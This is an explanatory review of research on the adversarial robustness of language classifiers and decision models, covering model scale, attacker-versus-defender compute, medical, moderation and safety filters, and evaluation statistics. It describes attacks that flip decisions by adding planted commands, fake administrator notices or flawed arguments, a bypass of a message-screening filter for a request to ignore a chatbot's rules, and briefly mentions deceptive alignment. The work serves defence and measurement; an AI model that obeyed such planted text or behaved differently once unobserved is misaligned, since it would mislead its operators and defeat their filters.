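Much of the evidence about brittle models comes from BERT and similar networks with a few hundred million weights, which are far smaller and less capable than current models. Larger models are often harder to fool, and some recent ones withstand most synonym swaps. But size does not help on every task, and attacks that add a misleading argument or a command still work well on models from 2026.

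### Signs that size helps

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* compares fine-tuned models of different sizes under an attack that uses the model's gradients to replace words with similar ones. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent for the smallest and largest versions of two model families.

| Task | T5, 60 million → 11 billion weights | OPT, 125 million → 13 billion weights |
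|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film reviews | 84.9 → 66.0 | 23.0 → 15.0 |
| AG's News, news topics | 58.1 → 15.3 | 25.9 → 18.1 |
| MRPC, paraphrases | 95.9 → 92.0 | 21.8 → 11.6 |
| SST-2, film-review sentences | 73.0 → 76.7 | 15.9 → 18.5 |

The larger model was harder to fool in six of the eight comparisons. The biggest gain was on news topics, where T5's accuracy under attack rose from 36% to 85%. On MRPC, however, a T5 with 770 million weights resisted the attack better than the one with 11 billion.

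Model family mattered more than size. On IMDB, the smallest OPT resisted the attack far better than a T5 with 88 times as many weights. However, the attack changed about 4% of the words in the OPT model's inputs and 13% in the T5's, so it may not have tested OPT as hard.

Other comparisons found no clear benefit from size. *PromptRobust* (2023) tested models that receive only a prompt, and the smallest, T5-large, withstood altered prompts about as well as ChatGPT. In Turbal and colleagues' experiments, the models with over a billion weights were easier to fool than the smaller ones on two of three tasks. Tamber and colleagues attacked three reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, all trained on the same 26 million comparisons of chatbot answers. The 3-billion model was generally the hardest to fool, and inserting an irrelevant sentence fooled the models more often as their size increased.

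### Fine-tuned classifiers from 7.6 million to 14 billion weights

These comparisons either cover few sizes or use models that differ in more than size. Howe and colleagues tested the effect of size more systematically. They fine-tuned ten Pythia models, which share a design and a pretraining dataset and range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Their main attack was GCG, which appends tokens optimised against the model being attacked.

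On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, it succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion weights than against the one with 124 million. On the simple task of deciding which of two words is longer, size made no difference.

Ordinary accuracy does not explain this pattern. The smallest Pythia model already classified at least 98% of the spam test correctly. On the word-length task, accuracy rose from about 88% to 96% with model size while robustness stayed the same, so a larger model can be better at a task without being harder to fool on it.

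Results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed, with size giving some protection on IMDB and on a task of choosing the less harmful of two chatbot replies, but none on spam. The differences between sizes were smaller than for Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of sizes, and suspect that Qwen2.5's huge pretraining dataset, much of it written by larger models, also contributed.

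Howe and colleagues also tested general-purpose versions of Qwen2.5, which answer in words and have had safety training. They attacked each model to get it to answer harmful questions it had previously refused, and larger models were consistently harder to fool. They think the safety training explains the cleaner trend, because larger models learn more from each adversarial example.

### What larger models gain from adversarial training

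Their evidence for this comes from adversarially training the classifiers. In each round, they attacked 200 more training examples, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples that mixed altered and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With further rounds, the rate fell below 5% for models of every size.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total because each round required more. Needing fewer rounds matters most when adversarial examples are scarce, for instance because people have to write or check them. When a program can generate unlimited examples, total computation matters more.

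Larger models also coped better when the attack changed slightly. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia spam classifiers against attacks that add text to the end of an input, then tested them with the attack text inserted 90% of the way through. The larger classifiers kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones gained protection more slowly or stopped improving. When the attack text came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Size seems to help models generalise, but only to attacks similar to those they were trained on.

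### Whether attackers or defenders gain from more computing power

An attacker can also spend more. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rises smoothly with the attacker's compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations the attack uses. If ρ is the success rate and κ is the compute, the relationship is roughly

ρ / (1 − ρ) = c κᵃ,

where c and a depend on the model and the task. If a were 0.5, quadrupling the compute would double the odds of success, raising a success rate of 2% to about 3.9%. There is no budget at which the attack suddenly starts to work.

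To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. They plotted both amounts on logarithmic scales. A straight line on such a chart means that

A = k Dˢ,

where D is the defender's compute, A is the compute the attacker needs for each input, k is a constant, and s is the slope of the line. With a slope of 1, doubling D doubles A, so an attacker who also doubles their spending stays at 2%.

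For every model size studied, the attacker could keep the same success rate by increasing their spending by a smaller factor than the defender did. On log scales, the slope of the attacker's required spending against the defender's was below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, when the defender doubles their spending, the attacker needs only 1.41 times as much to keep a 2% success rate. If the attacker also doubles their spending, the success rate rises above 2%. After ten doublings, the defender is spending 1,024 times as much, but the attacker needs only 32 times as much to stay at 2%. Defenders did even worse when the attack differed from the one they had trained against.

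Adversarial training can still help. It cut the success rate of one attack on Pythia spam classifiers from 50% to under 10% while using 0.001% as much compute as pretraining. The slope describes what happens as both sides keep increasing their compute, and it does not account for how many inputs an attacker wants to alter. The defender trains the model once, whereas the attacker must spend compute on every input, even if only 2% of the attacks succeed.

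Howe and colleagues think that very large models might reverse the attacker's advantage, because a defender can switch to a larger model as well as train the same one for longer. In an invented example, a small model needs ten rounds of adversarial training before an attacker has to make 100 attempts at improving the added text, and a model ten times larger needs only five rounds to become equally resistant. Each round takes ten times as much compute, so the defender uses five times as much in total. The attacker still makes 100 attempts, but each one runs the larger model, so the attacker uses ten times as much.

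In the experiments, larger models reduced the attacker's advantage but did not remove it. The prediction that defenders will eventually gain the advantage assumes that the trend continues well beyond 12 billion weights and that nobody finds a much more efficient attack. Defenders could also find more efficient methods, and Howe and colleagues mention training on altered internal vectors as one possibility. The case looks weaker for Qwen2.5, since before adversarial training its larger models took about as many attack steps to fool as its smaller ones. The prediction is a reasonable hypothesis, but it is not yet certain enough to plan a defence around.

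### Word swaps and arguments against newer decision models

The models in those experiments are now old. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer kind of system, the typed decision model, which returns a probability, one of several listed options or a level on a scale instead of writing text. The best known is Jev, from the company TypeSafe. Such models fall between fine-tuned classifiers and general-purpose models. They choose from a fixed set of answers, as a classifier does, but the user can write a new question and new options for each request.

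The test set has 862 questions on topics such as customer support and content moderation. For most of the twelve attack methods, another language model proposed edits and used Jev's response to each one to propose better ones. Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if Jev had answered correctly before the edit and the edit had not changed the correct answer. The table shows how often nine of the methods turned a correct decision into a wrong one.

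| Change to the input | Decisions flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| Options in a different order | 2.4 |
| One passage paraphrased | 8.0 |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 9.1 |
| Characters changed within words | 24.1 |
| Someone's opinion about the answer added | 57.5 |
| Irrelevant background added | 67.4 |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer added | 77.2 |
| Fake notice from an administrator added | 86.1 |
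| Command to give a wrong answer added | 92.0 |

Across all twelve methods, the attacks flipped 46.3% of correct decisions. When Hu and colleagues sent Jev the unchanged questions again, only 0.17% of the answers were wrong.

The 9.1% for synonyms is far below TextFooler's success rate against BERT, which it fooled most of the time, but much of the difference may come from stricter rules about what counts as a fair attack. Synonyms flipped 27.5% of decisions before the review removed edits that had changed the correct answer. When Morris and colleagues imposed strict rules on TextFooler, its success rate against BERT also fell to between 5% and 15%. Measuring how much newer models have improved would require testing old and new models with the same attack, rules and task.

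The flawed arguments are harder to dismiss. One question was what a direct answer to "How many disposable virtual cards can I make per day?" must provide. Jev correctly chose "limit" with a confidence of 1.00, both originally and after synonym changes and paraphrasing. The attack then added an argument that the answer must be the account balance because "the number of cards you can make depends on your balance". Jev switched to "balance" with a confidence of at least 0.96. The argument contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for commands would probably miss it.

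The review of the altered inputs is the weakest part of the experiment. Language models did most of it, and on a sample of 52 difficult cases, the first reviewer and another language model agreed only 75% of the time, little better than chance given how often each verdict occurred. Counting every input that the review removed as a failed attack would lower the overall success rate from 46.3% to 32.3%, still far above the rate of random errors.

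Other decision models have the same weakness. Hu and colleagues took the inputs they had optimised against Jev and gave them, unchanged, to eight openly available models. The inputs flipped between 34.0% and 51.7% of the models' correct decisions. Rewording and typos together flipped no more than about 12% for any model, so added text again caused most of the flips. Larger models were not consistently more robust. A model with 1 billion weights lost 51.7% of its correct decisions, one with 9 billion lost 45.5%, and one with 8 billion lost 34.5%, though these models also differ in design.

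Newer training methods didn't clearly help either. TypeSafe trained Jev with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions. To see whether this affects robustness, Hu and colleagues compared two versions of an open model that differed only in a stage of reinforcement learning. The attacks succeeded equally often against both. In a second pair, the attacks succeeded 2.6 percentage points more often against the version that had also learned to reason before answering, because it followed planted commands more often. Neither model had trained on adversarial examples, so this is not evidence against adversarial training.

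Acting only on confident answers and sending the rest to a person would not have caught all the errors in a test by Hu and colleagues. The test used questions that Jev had originally answered correctly with a confidence of at least 0.8. Under attack, 58.7% of its answers were still above that threshold, and 23.5% of those were wrong. An operator would have acted on a wrong answer in about 14% of the attacked cases, and a person would have had to review another 41%.

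Hu and colleagues also tried one attack on a real program, Agentgateway, which can use Jev to screen messages before they reach a chatbot. The program had rejected a message asking the chatbot to ignore its rules. After they inserted an argument that the message only requested a certain answer format, the message passed in all three attempts. This shows the attack can work outside a benchmark, but testing a single message isn't enough to estimate how often it would.

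### Whether the best general-purpose models are consistent

The strongest general-purpose models can also fail on easy questions when nobody is attacking them. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They added three close variants of each, for example with different names or a different layout, and asked 18 models all 544 questions six times. None of the models had been fine-tuned for the test.

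Besides ordinary accuracy, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that a model would be right 16 times in a row, four times on each question in a family of four. If the model got question j right cⱼ times out of six, its score for the family is the product, over the four questions, of

C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from n. Suppose a model makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family. Three of the questions contribute a factor of 1, and the fourth contributes 5/15, so the family's score is only 33%.

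| Model | Right on a single try (%) | Right all 16 times (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 |

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Some of this drop is expected because small error rates add up over 16 answers. The average would have been about 60% if the errors had been spread evenly and at random, but they were concentrated on certain questions. A model that failed one question usually answered the three variants correctly, so the failures often depended on details of the wording or the picture, as they do in adversarial examples.

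Newer and larger models generally did better. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on the stricter measure, compared with 49.7% for Fable 5.1, and the small, fast models were near the bottom. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 4 Neon, which beat the larger Gemini 4 Carbon.

The 86% figure probably understates how reliable these models are with text. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. On the stricter measure, the best nine models scored between 83% and 97% on families of questions without pictures, compared with 64% to 89% on those with pictures. Longer reasoning also helped much more with text. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and symbolic questions from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on visual questions by only three points.

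Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one of a group of earlier models got wrong, so the scores do not estimate how often current models fail in everyday use. Individual volunteers working without tools also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly. Nobody measured how consistent the volunteers would be over 16 answers.

Some of the mistakes resemble the shortcuts that fine-tuned classifiers learn. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail in a puzzle and solved the familiar version, or accepted a false premise. Fine-tuned models with up to 111 billion weights were also still biased towards common classes when they rated cyber threats.

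## What the failures mean in medicine, content moderation and safety filters

Some people write text to get past content filters, whereas most of the text that clinical software reads comes from people who want the software to work. How much the failures matter therefore depends on who might alter the input, which cases are rare, how serious an error would be and whether anyone checks the output. Nearly all the evidence comes from test sets, so it shows how classifiers can fail but not how often they have harmed anyone.

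### Attacks on biomedical models

In *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) tested four existing BERT-type models pretrained on scientific papers or hospital notes. They fine-tuned each model on five tasks, such as identifying how a treatment relates to a disease and deciding whether one clinical sentence entails another. They then attacked the models with four programs, including TextFooler and TextBugger, using synonyms from biomedical word vectors. The table shows scores averaged over the five tasks, which use different measures.

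| Model | Original text | Characters changed | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 87.4 | 66.5 | 68.4 |
| SciBERT | 87.1 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| BioMed-RoBERTa | 88.9 | 67.3 | 69.7 |
| Bio-ClinicalBERT | 87.6 | 67.1 | 69.0 |

The average drop was 21.0 points for character changes and 18.9 for word changes. Training on altered texts raised scores under attack by an average of 11.3 points and scores on ordinary text by 2.4 points. But the same programs produced the altered texts for both training and testing, so other attacks might still do more damage.

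The drops are much smaller than those Jin and colleagues measured. TextFooler lowered BioBERT's accuracy on clinical entailment from 85.6% to 68.5%, whereas it lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI to less than 10%. The two versions of TextFooler used different synonyms and similarity checks, so the smaller drops are not good evidence that the medical models are more robust.

Some of the attacks also changed the meaning of the text. In one of the paper's examples, a heart scan and other findings imply that "the patient has an acute STEMI", a type of heart attack. The attack replaced "acute" with "severe", and BioBERT's answer changed from "entailment" to "neutral". Moradi and Samwald count this as an error. But "acute" means the condition came on suddenly, and the findings don't clearly show it was severe, so "neutral" is a defensible answer.

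A doctor has no reason to try hundreds of wordings until a classifier fails. Billing may be an exception, because a hospital's income can depend on which codes the software assigns. Ordinary notes, with their typos, abbreviations and varied wording, are a better test for most other clinical uses.

### Typos and rewording in clinical text

Recent results on typos are fairly reassuring. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from tables of clinical trial results. Typing errors in a clinical term lowered its accuracy by 5.9 percentage points. Using lower case, brand names or abbreviations changed it by at most 1.3 points.

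*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests typed decision models, a class that includes Jev. Typos in 20% of the characters changed at most 3% of a small model's decisions on triage cases, compared with 28% on HANS, which tests for word-overlap shortcuts. A triage description usually contains several clues to how urgent the case is, so the model can miss one and still be right. Across all the tasks, typos changed 16.0% of decisions by a model with 0.8 billion weights, but only 8.0% by the 4-billion version.

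Rewording had a larger effect in eye care. In *RetiJev*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small decision models to grade eye diseases from clinical notes. They generated sets of findings, computed the correct grade from published rules, and had a language model write the findings up as a note. They kept a note only if a language model could recover exactly the same findings from it, which is a stricter check than a similarity score. A model trained on standard notes graded 99.6% of them correctly, but only 83.0% and 78.1% of the notes in two reworded sets. Adding paraphrases to the training data raised accuracy on the reworded sets to 99.5% and 97.4%. The patients were invented, so notes by real doctors may vary in ways that the paraphrases did not cover.

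*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, nine of which had extra medical training. GPT-4o-mini reworded each of 200 multiple-choice medical questions in ten ways, and 1,761 of the rewordings passed automatic checks and a clinician's review. Depending on the model and dataset, rewording changed the model's answer 7% to 17% of the time. For 15% to 37% of the questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Reframing the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones tended to cause the most changes. Extra medical training did not consistently make models less sensitive to rewording.

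These stability figures can mislead without accuracy figures beside them. The model with the 15% figure got only 29% of the original questions right, on a test with five options, so it had few right answers to lose. The model with the 37% figure was the most accurate on the same questions, at 72%. Alkaeed and colleagues also found that compressing the models' weights to save memory made some models less stable. For Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, the share of questions affected rose from 12% at full precision to 20% after compression. All these models are much weaker than the best current ones, but hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own computers may use models of this size.

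### Rare conditions

The results are worse for rare conditions. Hospitals record diagnoses with standard codes, and *Enhancing Rare Codes via Probability-Biased Directed Graph Attention for Long-Tail ICD Coding* (2025) notes that over 70% of the 26,096 codes in one large hospital dataset occur fewer than ten times.

*MERLIN-DDx* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned to predict such codes, using training data in which 153 common codes make up 82.8% of all occurrences. From the smallest model (0.6 billion weights) to the largest (32 billion), F1 rose from 31.6 to 40.1 on common codes (on a scale of 0 to 100) and from 0.6 to 9.6 on the rarest. Fine-tuning raised the F1 of a model with 8 billion weights on rare codes from 0.9 to 3.6. But neither fine-tuning nor size made up for having fewer than ten examples of a code.

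A classifier can fail completely on a class even with dozens of examples. *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2026) lists four diagnoses that its classifier never predicted correctly. Three had ten samples or fewer, but the fourth, severe depression with psychotic symptoms, had 55. Missing that diagnosis could matter far more to a patient than confusing two mild conditions.

Replacing the classifier with another kind of system may only shift the errors to different cases. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) compares fine-tuned classifiers with systems that assign codes through a multi-step workflow. The classifiers did worse on rare codes because their training data was skewed. The workflow systems did well on rare codes but scored close to zero on injuries and their external causes. The test used only 153 notes from one institution, so the size of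 these differences is uncertain.

General-purpose models also have trouble with rare diseases, so fine-tuning on skewed data is not the only reason models miss them. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), eight small open models named the right disease first in about 40% of cases when the disease was less rare, but in at most 5% when it was extremely rare. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, reached 22.4% on the rarest group when it reasoned before answering.

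The harm from a miss depends on how a hospital uses the output. A medical coder can add a missing billing code later. If a tool suggests diagnoses to a doctor, leaving out a rare disease could delay treatment, and the doctor may not notice the omission because few doctors see the disease often.

### Misinformation classifiers

People who post propaganda or spam have a clear motive to get past a classifier, and they can often try again after a platform removes a post. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, built a benchmark called BODEGA to test classifiers in this situation. It has four tasks:

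- Decide whether a news article comes from a highly partisan source.
- Decide whether a sentence uses a propaganda technique.
- Decide whether evidence from Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim.
- Decide whether a thread on Twitter began with a rumour.

Eight attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, targeted an LSTM, a fine-tuned BERT, and two versions of Google's Gemma with 2 and 7 billion weights, using about 400 texts per task. In one example, BERT-Attack tried 26 changes to a sentence that began "Despite the hysteria of the left". Replacing "Despite" with "Given" made the LSTM stop classifying the sentence as propaganda, although the loaded word "hysteria" remained.

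Most researchers set a minimum similarity and count how many attacks succeed. Przybyła and colleagues instead gave each attack a score of

C × M × S,

where C is 1 if the classifier's decision changed and 0 otherwise, M is the similarity in meaning according to a neural network, and S is the share of characters left unchanged, based on the number of edits. An attack that flips the decision with M = 0.7 and S = 0.9 therefore scores 0.63. The table shows the average score of the best attack when the attacker starts with misleading text that the classifier had caught. Higher scores mean that the classifier was easier to fool.

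| Task | LSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Gemma 7B was easier to fool than BERT on three of the four tasks, and the attack on fact checking scored 27% higher against Gemma than against BERT. Przybyła and colleagues conclude that newer and more accurate models are usually more vulnerable, and that a smaller model may be the better choice when attacks are likely.

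That conclusion is too broad. On partisan news, Gemma 7B was much harder to fool than any of the other models. When the attacks started from all texts, including credible ones, it was also harder to fool than BERT on propaganda and about equally hard on rumours. The researchers also trained BERT in full but used a form of LoRA for the Gemma models, so size was not the only difference. The results do show that a platform can't assume a larger model will make its filter more secure.

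To check the similarity scores, the team read the 20 highest-scoring texts that BERT-Attack produced against the LSTM in each task, and judged that the original label still applied to 82.5% of them. The rest included eight of the 20 rumour threads and five of the 20 fact-checking items. In one fact-checking item, the attack changed a film's year from 1986 to 1987, which made a true claim false. Because these attacks had the highest scores, the original label probably still applies to a smaller share of all successful attacks.

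Real attackers would also have less information than the simulated ones in BODEGA, which get confidence scores and unlimited queries. Przybyła and colleagues note that platforms reveal almost nothing about their moderation systems. The best attack on Gemma 7B needed about 2,300 queries for a partisan news article, which a platform could easily notice. It needed only about 110 for a propaganda sentence, which someone with many accounts might manage.

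Moderation can also go wrong without an attacker. The CivilComments models flagged harmless comments about some groups far more often than those about others, so a platform that automatically removed flagged comments would suppress discussion of those groups. A test that only measures how many harmful posts get through would miss this.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

A safety filter blocks dangerous output from another AI system, and a single miss could be serious. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a filter that almost never misses. They were thinking of future systems that could cause a catastrophe with one action. High average accuracy would not be enough for such systems, because the worst failures might be too rare to show up in ordinary tests or might occur only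 in unfamiliar conditions. They were also concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training but acts differently once it detects signs that training is over.

The team chose a harmless task that people could judge easily. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a classifier had to block any sentence that introduced a physical injury. The classifier was a DeBERTa-v3 with 304 million weights. They fine-tuned it on 166,210 passages, about 10% of which involved an injury, and repeated the injurious ones up to five times to reduce the imbalance. They then carried out three rounds of adversarial training:

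1. Contractors wrote passages that they believed were injurious but that the classifier scored below 0.05. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted as safe, 12,514 in all.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. This produced 4,904 more examples.

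After each round, the team retrained the classifier on all the data so far. Other contractors labelled every passage and judged only 46% of the first batch, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the third batch to be injurious. Deciding what counts as an injury was evidently difficult, and many passages that seemed to fool the classifier had not.

The team also set a very strict threshold, blocking any passage that scored above about 0.002. If the scores were accurate probabilities, this would mean treating a miss as about 500 times as bad as a false alarm. The filter rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but this did little damage because the story generator could write another sentence. Human raters preferred the filtered stories about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

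On 100,033 new passages, 2,447 of which contained an injury, the classifier missed two before adversarial training and two or three after each round. The strict threshold therefore produced most of the reliability on ordinary text. With so few misses, the test could not show whether adversarial training had helped. Redwood Research estimates that about 0.003% of the stories that passed the original filter would contain an injury, compared with 2.5% without a filter.

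People trying to fool the classifier found failures much faster. The table shows how many minutes contractors took on average to find one, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

At the original classifier's failure rate, someone sampling at random would have had to label about 30,000 passages to find one failure, at a cost of about $10,000. A contractor using the tool could find one for about $8. A very low error rate on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a filter will withstand a determined attacker.

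Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, and the final classifier also resisted most of the examples written against earlier versions. The remaining failures seemed milder. In the worst of ten sampled against the original classifier, a character had lost a hand, while the worst of ten against the final one only implied that someone's father had already died. But a single researcher rated these samples, and team members who used the tool found failures with more direct injuries. The contractors' examples may therefore make the final classifier look safer than it was.

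Ziegler and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had made the classifier more robust to the attacks it had trained on, without harming its performance on ordinary text. They called for stronger attacks and better ways to measure very low failure rates. Discussing Redwood Research's report, one reader objected that doubling an attacker's effort was a small gain, since they had hoped for an improvement of several orders of magnitude. A Redwood researcher agreed that the team had made more progress attacking the classifier than defending it. Redwood Research later added a note that the report's tone had been too positive, given its "somewhat weak results".

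The classifier was tiny by current standards, and the team expected a larger one to do substantially better. They did not think size alone would solve the problem, because larger models would still misunderstand some things that people understand. The strict threshold may also be harder to use elsewhere. A story generator can easily replace a blocked sentence, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be of little use.

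### When an imperfect classifier is still useful

A brittle classifier can still be better than the alternative. Przybyła and colleagues recommend using classifiers to decide which posts people should review first, not to make the final decision. They point out that many altered texts look odd to people, so a reviewer might notice an attack that the model misses. They did not test how well classifiers and reviewers work together.

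A classifier that attackers can fool can still help moderators choose which posts to read. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a platform receives 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its staff can read 5,000. If they choose posts at random, they will find about 50 harmful ones. If they read the 5,000 that a classifier ranks as most suspicious, they might find 700. If half of the harmful posts are disguised so well that the classifier ranks them no higher than harmless ones, the staff would still find about 370, more than seven times as many as by reading at random.

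But they would never see the other 630. Reviewing flagged posts corrects only false alarms. To find misses, the staff would also have to read some posts that the classifier had ranked low. In this example, a random sample of 500 such posts would contain only about three harmful ones, which is enough to show that there is a problem but too few to fix it.

Reviewers in medicine often have more time and information. A coder can check suggested codes against the full patient record, and a drug reviewer who uses a classifier to find paragraphs can still read the whole label. Manual coding is itself slow, expensive and prone to error. In the data for *MERLIN-DDx*, 153 codes account for most of the occurrences, so a tool that handled only common codes well could take over much of the routine work and leave the rest to people. The best model in that experiment had an F1 of 40.1 on common codes, which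 is not good enough for this. A coder would also have to look for codes the tool had missed, and might do so less carefully after seeing many correct suggestions.

Human review is harder to rely on for safety filters. Ziegler and colleagues assumed that people could check tens of thousands of outputs during training but not the hundreds of millions that a deployed system might produce. If 2.5% of 100 million outputs were harmful and a filter missed two in every 2,447 of them, about 2,000 harmful outputs would get through even if nobody was trying to fool it. That might be acceptable for violence in fiction, especially since 2.5 million would get through without a filter, but not if any one of them could cause a catastrophe.

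Hiding scores and limiting attempts would make attacks harder than they were for Redwood Research's contractors, and could deter someone with a weak motive, such as a bored user. They are less reliable against a determined group, because once one member finds a working input, the others can reuse it until the operator notices.

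## Whether the failures are measured well enough before deployment

### An attack that barely changes accuracy

An attack on a rare class can make a classifier nearly useless while hardly changing its accuracy. Suppose contractors file 10,000 maintenance reports with an airline, 100 of which describe a dangerous fault, and a classifier picks out reports for inspectors to read. It catches 80 of the dangerous reports (80% recall) and correctly passes 98% of the harmless ones (98% specificity). Some contractors who want to avoid inspections then find wordings that still describe the fault but get past the classifier, hiding 60 of the 80 dangerous reports it used to catch. Recall falls from 80% to 20%, but accuracy falls only from 97.8% to 97.2%.

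| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous reports caught | 80 | 20 |
| Dangerous reports missed | 20 | 80 |
| False alarms | 198 | 198 |
| Accuracy | 97.82% | 97.22% |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| Precision | 29% | 9% |

The attack lowers accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. The attack success rate is also 0.6% over all 9,782 reports that the classifier originally got right, but 75% over the 80 dangerous ones among them.

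The inspectors may not notice the attack either, because a drop from 80 detected faults to 20 could also mean that the aircraft has become safer.

Even the original recall figure is uncertain, because it is based on only 100 dangerous reports. With 80 caught, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 87%. A test set of 1,000 reports would contain about ten dangerous ones, and catching eight of them would give an interval from 49% to 94%.

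### Equal test scores, different models

An ordinary test can also fail to distinguish models that have learned different things. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the random starting weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MultiNLI examples, and two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of them on average.

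They then tested the models on HANS, the set of sentence pairs that exposes when a model relies on word overlap. The table shows percentage accuracy on four kinds of pair in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it.

| What the model must understand | Example | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object | The doctor visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0 | 19 | 66 |
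| Prepositional phrases | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. → The artists saw the manager. | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Conjunctions | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. → The athlete saw the judge. | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passives | The student was stopped by the doctor. → The student stopped the doctor. | 0 | 1 | 4 |

An engineer who trained only one of these models could not tell from its MultiNLI score of about 84% where the model fell in these ranges. The single BERT in the original HANS experiments got every pair with a swapped subject and object wrong, which put it at the bottom of the range. The best of the 100 models scored only 66% on those pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

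The models seem to have settled on different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found the models that did well on these pairs in separate basins of the loss from those that did badly. A basin is a region of weight settings where the loss is low. Moving gradually from one model's weights to another's keeps the loss low if both are in the same basin and raises it if they are not.

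Choosing the run with the best validation score may not help. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on the paraphrase dataset MRPC. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores did only 0.09% better than average on the test set. Test error varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the paper estimates that the models' true error rates on text of this kind varied by only 0.21 points. Most of the apparent differences therefore came from which examples were in the test set. For the larger BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so the differences between runs were mostly real.

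*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the same training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently elsewhere. The paper calls this underspecification and finds it in image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. Even a change as arbitrary as a new random seed could lead to different behavior. The differences appeared in stress tests, which check how a model handles a particular difficulty that matters in practice.

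The spread between runs helps an engineer decide what to do. If some runs do much better than others, as with the swapped subjects and objects, the engineer can train several models and use a stress test to choose between them. The 2020 paper suggests that this need not reduce ordinary accuracy. If every run fails, as with passives, choosing between them won't help, and the engineer has to change the data or the model.

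Most of this evidence comes from BERT, and few teams could afford to fine-tune a current large model 100 times. But the concern still applies in medicine. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer, uses clinicians' experience to correct prediction models that may score well without behaving as clinicians need. Kelly and colleagues found that the best general-purpose models of 2026 also give inconsistent answers to close variants of easy questions.

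### What a test without failures can rule out

Suppose a model passes n random tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

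p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million would take three million tests.

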